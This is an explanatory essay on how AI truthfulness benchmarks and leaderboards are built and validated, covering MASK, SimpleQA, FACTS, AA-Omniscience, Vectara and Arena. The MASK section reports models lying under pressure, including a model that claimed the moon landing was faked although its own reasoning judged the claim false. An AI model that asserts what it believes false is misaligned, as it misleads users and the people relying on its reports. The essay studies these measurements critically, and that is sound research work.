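# Who validates the benchmarks and leaderboards that rank AI models for truthfulness

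## What a truthfulness leaderboard is and what it means to validate one

A truthfulness leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by how often their answers are true. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write fluently even when they have the facts wrong. Each leaderboard is based on a benchmark, which is a set of questions and a method of scoring the answers. Laboratories quote their scores when they release a model, companies consult the rankings before they buy, and journalists report which model ranks first. Validating a leaderboard means gathering evidence that its ranking reflects real differences in truthfulness and not quirks of the questions or the scoring.

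The final rank cannot provide that evidence because it depends on a series of decisions, and a fault in any of them can change it.

### From one question to a rank

Suppose a leaderboard includes the question "What was the US poverty rate in 2020?" *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact as an example and gives 11.4% as the correct answer.

Somebody has to decide which questions belong in the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 43.3% used new questions written by hand, 42.6% reused material from older benchmarks, and 31.2% included items generated by language models (many did more than one of these). Some 12.3% relied solely on data that was easy to get, which can produce a lopsided sample. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics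 exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Similarly, a model that scores well on questions about American statistics may not do well on questions about drug doses.

The makers also supply the reference answer, which they treat as correct. Our question has two defensible answers because it does not name a poverty measure, and the US Census Bureau publishes both an official rate and a supplemental one, which differ. A model can therefore give a defensible answer and still be marked wrong. Reference answers can also simply be mistaken. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists labelling errors among the ordinary distortions of benchmark scores, alongside contamination, which is a model's exposure to the test questions or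 answers.

Next, whoever runs the test puts the question to the model, and must decide how to word the instructions, how many attempts to allow and whether the model may search the web. These choices can affect the results considerably. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its results on 14 benchmarks with those of HELM, an earlier large study, for three models that both had tested. On ten benchmarks the rankings broadly matched, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order). On the other four, where software compared the model's free text with a fixed label, the correlation was 0.25. Desai and colleagues attribute this to prompting, because HELM's team had shown the models worked examples first and their own team had not. Three models are very few to rank, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

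If the model now replies "roughly one American in nine", a program that searches for the string "11.4%" will reject the answer, but a lenient human would probably accept it. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some questions, and 17.1% used a model judge, an AI model that grades other models' answers. To grade a longer answer, the grader may first have to break it into atomic claims, single statements that someone can check. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that the way the text is split determines the number of claims, and so the denominator of the score. The benchmark's makers choose the judge and write its instructions. If the judge is equally harsh on every model, all the scores fall but the ranking stays mostly the same. Errors that affect some models more than others are worse, and they can arise if, for instance, a judge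 favours answers from models in its own family.

Even with perfect questions and a perfect grader, the scoring rule can decide which model wins. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right. A second gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 40 by replying "I don't know". The first model wins by share of correct answers, 60 to 50. If a correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero, the second wins, 40 to 20. The leaderboard's makers have to judge how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, and checking the answers cannot settle that. The "hallucination rate", the share of output that is false or unsupported, also depends on which questions are counted. The second model's rate is 10% of all questions, or 17% of the questions it answered.

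The operator then averages the verdicts. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.5 points. A lead of one or two points may therefore be due to chance. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

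The last part of a leaderboard is the rank. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. Four models with scores between 94.20 and 96.28 therefore share first place. This method is more careful than sorting by raw score, but it can place a model higher because its score was measured less precisely. Claude Opus 4 (Thinking), at 87.87 ± 3.76, ranks fifth, while a model at 89.67 ± 0.76 ranks seventh, because fewer models have intervals wholly above the wider one.

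Faults at separate steps also compound. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, imagines an evaluation that loses 30% of the valid signal in its tasks, 20% in its simulated users and 25% in its grading, which leaves 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). He offers this as a heuristic, not a theorem. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, which they often will not be, especially when models from one company handle several of the steps.

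### Factuality, grounding and honesty

"Truthful" can mean several things. Factuality means that the claims in an answer are true. Grounding means that a document the user supplied supports those claims, even if the document is wrong. Honesty means that the answer matches what the model takes to be true.

If a report misprints the 2020 poverty rate as 14.1%, a model that repeats that figure in a summary gives an answer that is grounded but not factual. A model that silently corrects it to 11.4% gives one that is factual but not grounded. Honesty depends instead on what the model takes to be true. If a developer trained a model on doctored statistics until it answered 14.1% whenever anyone asked neutrally, that answer would be honest but wrong. If the model then said 11.4% under pressure from a user, the statement would be true but the model would be dishonest, because it would be asserting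 something it takes to be false.

Most leaderboards measure factuality or grounding, which require only an answer and something to compare it with. A test of honesty also needs a measurement of what the model believes, and it is not obvious how to get one. MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is one attempt. Ren and colleagues ask each model about a fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they treat the result as the model's belief. They also give the model a human-written prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. A model judge extracts the figure or yes-or-no position from each reply, and a program compares them. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as inaccurate.

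Across 27 models, accuracy correlated strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall as computing power increased (−0.60). In a summary of *The MASK Benchmark* for the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, the team cautioned that other versions of the honesty metric gave weaker correlations, and said it was confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

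A newer model also did well on factuality but less well on honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a net score of 0.57 on a factuality benchmark, AA-Omniscience, slightly below Claude Mythos 5 (within the error bars) and ahead of all other Claude models. On MASK, the same model was less honest than the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. When a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) steered it toward claiming that the moon landing was faked, it made the claim even though its written reasoning had identified it as false. Anthropic ran both tests itself, but a company is unlikely to invent an unfavorable result like the one on honesty. A model can be both accurate and honest, though. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview by an individual researcher who tested seven newer models, reports that most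 of them fit the original pattern but that two were both very accurate and far more honest than the trend would predict.

Whether MASK measures honesty is open to dispute. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model instructed to play a deceptive character may be role-playing without intending to deceive anyone, and that some prompts may change what the model believes. The moon-landing answers could also be read as role-play. Ren and colleagues anticipated this problem and excluded obviously fictional scenarios and prompts that cite "new evidence", which probably reduces it without eliminating it. Scale Labs also counts evasive replies, and replies from models with no stable belief, as not lying. These make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses, so a model can raise its honesty score by lacking stable beliefs.

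### Reliability and validity

The dispute over MASK is about validity, which is whether the test measures the right thing. Reliability is whether repeating the test would give the same result. If the reference answer for our question wrongly reads 14.1%, every grader will mark the correct answer, 11.4%, as an error on every run. The result is repeatable but wrong, which is why Caban warns against treating agreement among raters as proof of a sound measurement when they all see the same distorted input.

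Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. The term comes from psychologists, who have long had to ask this of their questionnaires because they cannot observe personality traits directly. Kearns applies the idea to AI, arguing that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity.

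A benchmark's name can misdescribe what it measures. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models and found that the rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled the rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests.

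Convergent validity is the idea that different tests of the same thing should agree. If two leaderboards are both presented as measuring factuality but rank the same models in opposite orders, at least one is wrong or they define factuality differently. Agreement is harder to interpret, because tests can also agree when they share a scoring method. Desai and colleagues studied what made rankings similar across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Whether two benchmarks both used a model judge strongly predicted similarity (a coefficient of 0.526), but whether they were presented as measuring the same concept did not (−0.058). When scoring formats were divided more finely, the shared concept did predict similarity, though less than the format did. None of these benchmarks tested factuality. Even so, similar rankings are not enough for two truthfulness leaderboards that rely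 on model judges to validate each other.

### When two graders agree

People usually check a model judge by grading a sample of the same answers by hand and counting how often the verdicts match. Ren and colleagues did this for 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. Even a high raw percentage can be almost useless when most answers are correct.

Suppose a careful person marks 95 of 100 answers correct and 5 wrong. Judge A is useless because it accepts every answer. Judge B catches four of the five wrong answers but also rejects four correct ones.

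| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Correct answers rejected | 0 of 95 | 4 of 95 |
| Raw agreement with the person | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 95% | 87.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Both judges agree with the person 95% of the time, but Judge A does so by marking every answer "correct". Cohen's kappa separates them by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader says "correct". The formula is κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The person says "correct" 95% of the time, so chance agreement for Judge A is also 95% and kappa is zero. Judge B says "correct" 92% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or 0.59.

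The value of 86.4% agreement therefore depends on how common lies were in the sample. Ren and colleagues tabulate lying rates for ten models, which lied in 43% of examples on average. If both graders chose only between "lie" and "not a lie" and called lies at about that rate, kappa would be around 0.72. At a rate of 10%, the same agreement would give a kappa of about 0.24.

Kappa suits studies in which the same two graders mark every item. Caban recommends related statistics, such as Krippendorff's alpha, for panels whose members change. Kappa also changes sharply when errors are rare. If Judge B had caught three wrong answers instead of four, its kappa would have dropped from 0.59 to 0.47, so a useful sample needs plenty of wrong answers. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found no chance-corrected figure in 26 of them. He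 picked the papers to illustrate known failings, so this is not a rate for the whole field.

A high kappa is also evidence only about the grader. It doesn't show whether the questions were well chosen, the reference answers were right or the scoring rule was sensible. Many such figures, including the 86.4% for MASK, come from the people who built the test, so it matters which of these steps anyone outside the leaderboard has checked.

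## What the main leaderboards count as truthful

Readers take scores from SimpleQA, FACTS, AA-Omniscience, Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard and Arena's factuality ranking as measures of truthfulness, but the scores are based on quite different tasks. Models answer obscure questions from memory in some of these tests, and summarise an article, describe a picture or chat with members of the public in others. The leaderboards also differ in how they treat a model that says it doesn't know.

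### Short questions with one answer

The easiest claims to check are short answers to questions that have only one correct answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes 4,326 such questions, written by people the company hired to browse the web and write them. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers agreed. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions are still faulty. Most of the questions also had to draw a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two older OpenAI models, so GPT-4o's score of under 40% is a poor guide to how often it was wrong in ordinary use.

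A ChatGPT model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst is correct, and one that only says it doesn't know is not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because contradicting the reference answer counts as an error even when the reply expresses doubt.

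OpenAI left open whether models that give accurate short answers on SimpleQA also write accurate long ones. Developers still quote the test, often in a revised version called SimpleQA Verified. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports 54.5% accuracy on that version for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Google's own leaderboard, FACTS, includes a test of the same type. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) call it FACTS Parametric, after the parameters in which a model stores what it learned in training. They started with questions that many users had shown interest in and had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the answers using a search engine. They kept only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and that none of five freely downloadable models answered correctly. Three people then checked each question and answer, which left 2,104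 questions, including who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades each reply three times, and Cheng and colleagues average the grades.

A companion test, FACTS Search, has 1,884 questions and gives every model the same web search tool. Many of the questions take several steps. For one, the model must identify three boxers from their Olympic records and then add up their birth years.

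Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, replaced most of this human labour with software in *AA-Omniscience*. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write, filter and revise the benchmark's 6,000 questions, based on authoritative publications. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences, and models answer them without tools. For one question, the model must name the county of a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing might suit models of its own family.

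Artificial Analysis first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. By the summer of 2026 it was using a newer Gemini model, which it replaced in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The grader chooses from four grades, one of which is "partially correct". For example, if the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8, a reply of 25 is partially correct. The grader's original instructions are not entirely consistent about how to grade close answers. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28.

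Artificial Analysis halved the test to 3,000 questions in version 1.1, which it launched in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. It also renamed the main score from the Omniscience Index to the Net Score, and warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

### Answers about a document or a picture

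Vectara's leaderboard measures grounding, although the company often describes it in terms of factual accuracy. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, gives each model an article and tells it to write a short summary using only that article. HHEM, a detector that Vectara trained and also sells, scores the summary between 0 and 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

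Vectara's hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that fail. Articles the model declines to summarise are not counted. If a model summarises 1,000 articles and 100 of the summaries fail, its rate is 10%. If it had declined 50 of the articles it failed on, its rate would have been 50 out of 950, or 5.3%. Vectara publishes an answer rate so that readers can see how often a model declines, and its launch chart of the 25 best models left out any that answered less than 95% of the time. The model in this example would have answered exactly 95%, so that cutoff would not have excluded it.

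Longer summaries are also more likely to fail, because the verdict covers the whole summary. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, and the detector catches every unsupported claim, 4.9% of five-claim summaries and 18.2% of twenty-claim summaries will fail. The prompt caps a summary at a fifth of the article's length, which limits the difference between models but doesn't remove it. Vectara also publishes average summary lengths, but the rate doesn't account for how much of the article a summary covers.

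Vectara rebuilt the leaderboard in late 2025 because the best models' scores had bunched together. It increased the number of articles from 1,000 to more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), added technical manuals and legal, medical and financial texts, and rewrote the prompt. Hallucination rates rose as a result. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro, which led FACTS a few weeks later, had 13.6%. A buyer who compares a rate from the old leaderboard with one from the new would blame the model for a higher rate caused by harder articles.

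FACTS Grounding works in a similar way but guards against empty answers. Its documents are also up to 32,000 tokens long, and two model judges from different companies decide whether the document supports everything in the reply. One unsupported claim fails the whole reply. The judges also fail replies that don't properly address the request. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that reply, and a similarly vague summary could pass on Vectara's measure.

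FACTS Multimodal, in which models answer questions about images, applies the same two requirements using lists of facts that people wrote for each image. A reply must cover the essential facts and must not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One model's reply about a mural of the alphabet covered all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's signature as white and inside the mural, when the name was in black underneath.

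This standard is strict enough to change which model looks best. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its replies and GPT-5 in 59.9%, but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% against 58.8%). On the combined measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5, 46.9% to 44.1%.

### The average of four tasks

The FACTS Score is the plain average of a model's accuracy on the Parametric, Search, Grounding and Multimodal tests. At launch in December 2025, four of the fifteen models had these results:

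| | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored less than a point apart overall. But Claude was far better at work such as summarizing contracts, scoring 62.1% on Grounding against o3's 36.2%, while o3 was far better at answering from memory. Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked first overall, came fourth on Grounding, about five points behind the model it replaced.

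The average suits a user who spends a quarter of their time on each task and is equally bothered by failure at any of them, but few people fit that description. It also combines grounding with factuality, so a model that adds unsupported material to summaries can offset this by answering more trivia questions correctly.

Equal weights don't give the tasks equal influence on the ranking either. Across the fifteen models, Parametric scores ran from 15.8 to 76.4, a range of about 61 points, while Search scores ran only from 60.0 to 83.8. Recall of obscure facts from Wikipedia therefore affected the ranking more than the ability to use a search engine. That is odd for a score that Google presents as a balanced assessment, since many people now use models that can search. Cheng and colleagues say that the four results are most informative when taken separately. By March 2026 the tasks had different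 leaders, with the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listing GPT-5.2 first on Grounding with 76.17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on Search and Parametric.

### Claims from real conversations

Arena runs a website where people send a request to two models and vote for the better reply. Voters rarely check facts, so a fluent reply with mistakes can win. In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that accounts for factuality, which Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines as agreement with "verifiable information from credible sources on the internet". Readers have to switch this ranking on, and the default ranking still uses votes alone.

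Arena has no reference answers, because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. It takes a random sample of these contests and extracts the individual claims from both replies, leaving out opinions, fiction and anything a web search could not settle. Search agents, which are models that look things up online, estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using claims it has already established as true or false, so that claims rated at 80% should be true about 80% of the time. The reply with the higher average probability wins, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.

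Arena had labelled more than two million claims by the launch, and found about 87% of those in ordinary chats to be true. Its launch post does not name the models that do the checking or give their measured accuracy. The help page, last updated on July 15, adds only that each claim has several verifiers.

A definition that relies on web sources also depends on the date. Arena's help page gives the statement that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall as an example of incorrect information. That height has been correct since 2022, when a new antenna raised the tower from 324 metres.

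Averaging favours replies that say little. A reply with one claim rated at 95% beats a reply with ten claims that average 90%, although the longer reply probably contains nine true statements. Padding a reply with obvious truths could also raise its score. If one of four claims is false, adding six true ones raises the share of true claims from 75% to 90%. Arena concedes that its method favours saying little, calling its checks "very pedantic" and noting that a model which makes no claims at all is perfectly factual but useless.

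The rules for abstention follow from this. If only one reply contains checkable claims, Arena records a tie if they are true overall and a loss for that reply if they are false overall. If neither reply contains any, the contest doesn't affect the factuality part of the ranking. A model that makes no checkable claims therefore never loses on factuality, even to an opponent that answers correctly. Arena relies on its voters to penalize unhelpful models.

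To combine votes and factuality it uses a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of paired contests into ratings. If two models have ratings x and y, the first should beat the second with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − y))). A computer searches for the set of ratings that best fits the results, by minimising a measure of misfit called the loss. Arena minimises two losses together:

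total loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factuality results

The weight w is 25%, and readers cannot change it. A small technical term also keeps the ratings from becoming extreme. Suppose voters prefer model X to model Y 60% of the time, but X's results against Y on factuality average only 30%. If these are the only two models and each loss is averaged over its contests, the best fit gives X a winning probability of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 52.5%. X's lead on the scale used for chess ratings shrinks from about 70 points to 17. At a weight of one third, the two models would tie.

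Arena says it chose 25% to keep models with poor factuality from reaching the top while still counting users' preferences. That is a judgement about what users need, and a hospital and a screenwriter would probably judge it differently.

### How much a wrong answer costs

The question-and-answer tests have to make a similar judgement about abstention. Consider three imaginary models that each face the same 100 questions.

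| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong | 36 | 15 | 29 |
| Abstained | 4 | 45 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Omniscience Index | 24 | 25 | 41 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 37.5% | 27.3% | 29.3% |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | 90% | 25% | 96.7% |

The Omniscience Index adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention or a partially correct answer. Jackson and colleagues scale it from −100 to 100. Model B scores just above model A on the index, although A answers 50% more questions correctly. Model C has the highest accuracy and index score of the three, but also the worst hallucination rate.

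This happens because AA-Omniscience defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get right, including partial answers and abstentions. Model C failed to get 30 questions right and answered 29 of them wrongly, so its rate is 29/30. Model A's rate is 36/40. C gives fewer wrong answers than A and more right ones, but its rate is higher because it has so few questions left on which to abstain.

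The company's own results contain a case like this. At launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led the index with 4.8 and had an accuracy of 36%, so about 31% of its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) put its hallucination rate at 48%. Later standings on the same version of the test, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, show Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43. That means wrong answers to 24% of the questions and a hallucination rate of about 73%. The newer model was wrong less often, but its hallucination rate was half as high again. (The company had changed its grader in the meantime, which is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.)

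At the other extreme, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in those later standings, at 1%. When it didn't give the right answer, it hardly ever gave a wrong one. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero.

The hallucination rate measures what a model does when it lacks the answer. This is useful for a model that can look things up, since one that detects gaps in its knowledge will search when it should. But the rate doesn't measure how likely a given answer is to be false. The share of given answers that are false is a better measure of that, and on it C is close to B and well ahead of A. The hallucination rate also compares models on different questions. C's 30 failures are probably the hardest in the set, while B's 60 must include many easier ones.

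The winner on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* again depends on the measure. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest Net Score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The published figures imply that Carbon gets roughly 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, while Fable gets 68 right and 22 wrong. With a full-point penalty for each wrong answer, Carbon leads by eight points. With a half-point penalty, the two would be about level, and with no penalty, Fable would lead by nine.

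Artificial Analysis uses another formula to include the test in its overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Out of a possible 15 points, the imaginary model B would get 7.75, C about 7.2 and A 6.5. B would therefore gain the most from the test in the overall ranking, even though it comes last on accuracy and well behind C on the company's own Net Score.

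### Whether scoring encourages guessing

Jackson and colleagues penalise wrong answers because of an argument Kalai and co-authors made in 2025. Most benchmarks score a model by its share of correct answers, so declining to answer earns the same as a mistake. A guess might be right, so it can only help. Developers who train and select models to do well on such benchmarks will end up with models that guess confidently when they should admit ignorance.

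If a wrong answer loses λ points and a model believes its best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score from guessing is p − λ(1 − p). This is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. With a penalty of one point, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of nine points raises the threshold to 90%.

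The main measure in FACTS Parametric is accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy for maximizing it. OpenAI's o4 mini got 20.4% of the questions right and abstained on 10.5%, so it answered about 69% wrongly. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and abstained on 67.6%, so it answered about 16% wrongly. o4 mini ranks higher on accuracy, which goes into the FACTS Score, even though it gave about four times as many false answers.

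Cheng and colleagues also publish an F1 score, which OpenAI's researchers had used for SimpleQA. It is the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower figure) of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. With c correct answers, i wrong ones and a abstentions, it equals 2c / (2c + 2i + a), so an abstention adds half as much to the denominator as a mistake. This weakens the incentive to guess but does not remove it, because a guess still raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.6 gains by answering when it is only 31% sure. GPT-5 mini does score higher than o4 mini on this measure, but only by 24.2 to 21.6.

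The five leaderboards therefore give a developer quite different reasons to make a model speak or stay silent:

| Measure | Effect of "I don't know" | When an attempt helps the score |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric accuracy | Same as a wrong answer | Always |
| F1 (SimpleQA) | Half the cost of a wrong answer | Confidence above half the current F1 |
| AA-Omniscience Net Score | Zero, between right and wrong | Confidence above 50% |
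| Vectara hallucination rate | Article drops out | Risk of failure below the model's own average |
| Arena, factuality part only | Never a loss | Never, if the other reply makes no claims |

The claim about developers is the part of the argument that needs evidence. OpenAI released o4 mini in April 2025 and GPT-5 mini that August, when most benchmarks still scored plain accuracy. Yet the company produced a model that abstained on two thirds of the questions. Accuracy scores evidently don't force developers to build models that guess, though they may well push them in that direction.

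A good objection to any fixed penalty is that the harm from a wrong answer depends on who is asking. A wrong guess in a pub quiz does almost no harm, and a researcher who plans to check every lead may prefer a doubtful name to none. For a drug dose, a nine-point penalty might be too lenient. No single penalty is right for a mixed set of questions on law, health and software, and a modest change in the penalty can alter which of two leading models is ahead, as the case of Carbon and Fable shows.

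When the questions are very hard, a fixed penalty can also rank a model highly for refusing to answer. Only three of the 36 models in the original AA-Omniscience results scored above zero, so one that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues point out that no model did this, since even the one that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. That would raise the other models' scores relative to one that refused everything, which would still score zero, but the size of the penalty would be no less arbitrary.

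The objection also applies to plain accuracy, which in effect sets the penalty for wrong answers at zero, a value that suits hardly any serious use. It is an objection to relying on a single headline number. A test can at least tell models what the penalty is, as exams with negative marking usually do. The original AA-Omniscience instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not by how much. A cautious model that is 60% sure of an answer might therefore abstain, and would lose an average of 0.2 points each time. Leaderboards could also publish each model's counts of correct, wrong, partial and abstained answers, so that a hospital and a quiz-app developer could each apply their own penalty.

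## Who checks the questions and the reference answers

Counts of correct and wrong answers are only as reliable as the reference answers used to grade them. A reference answer is a factual claim by whoever wrote the question, and it needs evidence like any other claim. That evidence is unusually easy to examine for SimpleQA, because OpenAI published the results of its own checks and Google later reviewed the same questions.

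### How OpenAI checked SimpleQA

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that two hired workers, called trainers, had to agree on each answer and also had to cite pages from at least two different websites. OpenAI then gave 1,000 randomly chosen finished questions to a third trainer, whose answers matched the reference answers 94.4% of the time.

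That left 56 mismatches, which Wei and colleagues examined by hand. In 15 cases the third trainer was right and the software grader had misjudged the answer. In 7 the trainer had answered incompletely, and in 6 had contradicted their own source. The other 28 were real faults in the questions, or 2.8% of the sample, the basis for OpenAI's estimate of about 3%. Allowing only for sampling error, the rate across all 4,326 questions could be between about 1.9% and 4.0%, or roughly 80 to 170 questions.

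This estimate includes only faults that made the third trainer disagree. If a Wikipedia article gives the wrong year, all three trainers may copy it, and the question passes every check. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. Requiring a second website may not catch the error, since many sites take their facts from Wikipedia. If 1% of the 944 matching answers were wrong for this reason, the true error rate would be 3.7%.

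Questions with two correct answers can also pass the check. One SimpleQA question turned out to have two because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. If each trainer is equally likely to find either year, the third trainer will match the reference answer half the time, so the check will catch half of these questions. If one year dominates the search results, the check will catch fewer.

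*ListQA* (2026), a newer benchmark that asks for lists of facts, has the same limitation. It checked 481 reference answers against the Wikipedia tables they came from and found 8 errors (1.7%), mostly due to ambiguous wording. This is good evidence that the annotators read the tables correctly, but the check didn't test whether the tables are right.

### Questions that OpenAI's models got wrong

While writing a question, the trainer saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to start again if none was wrong. This kept the test difficult, but it may also have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

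Suppose companies X and Y have equally good models. Each model answers 600 of 1,000 draft questions correctly, including 450 that both get right. If the writers keep only the 400 questions that X's model missed, X's model scores zero on them and Y's model gets 150 right, or 37.5%. OpenAI's rule was much milder, since one failure in four was enough to keep a question, and its later models presumably share only some of the gaps in GPT-4's knowledge. The bias against OpenAI's models should therefore be smaller than the bias against X's model in this example, but it probably exists.

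Wei and colleagues used Anthropic's models to check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, so the test was hard for both. But the questions could still be biased against OpenAI's models, because GPT-4o might have led by more on questions chosen without reference to any model.

Selecting questions that a model gets wrong also tends to raise the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose 2% of draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and the model used as a filter answers 60% of the other questions correctly. The filter keeps 40% of those sound questions but nearly all the faulty ones, because a correct reply that doesn't match the reference answer is marked wrong. The faulty share rises to 2 / (2 + 0.4 × 98), or 4.9%, and the second trainer has to catch the extra errors.

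### What Google removed

Google's researchers reviewed the test in 2025. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and tracked the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro along the way:

| Step | Removed | Left | Gemini 2.5 Pro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3 |
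| Drop questions with similar meanings | 224 | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions with similar wording | 207 | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Drop ambiguous or conflicting non-numerical answers | 101 | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Drop conflicting numerical answers | 44 | 1,073 | 56.5 |
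| Accept a range for numerical answers | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop questions that leading models all answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the cuts had nothing to do with wrong answers. For instance, the original test had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which made up 2.7% of a model's score. Haas and colleagues suspect that the way OpenAI rewarded its trainers encouraged them to reuse a template.

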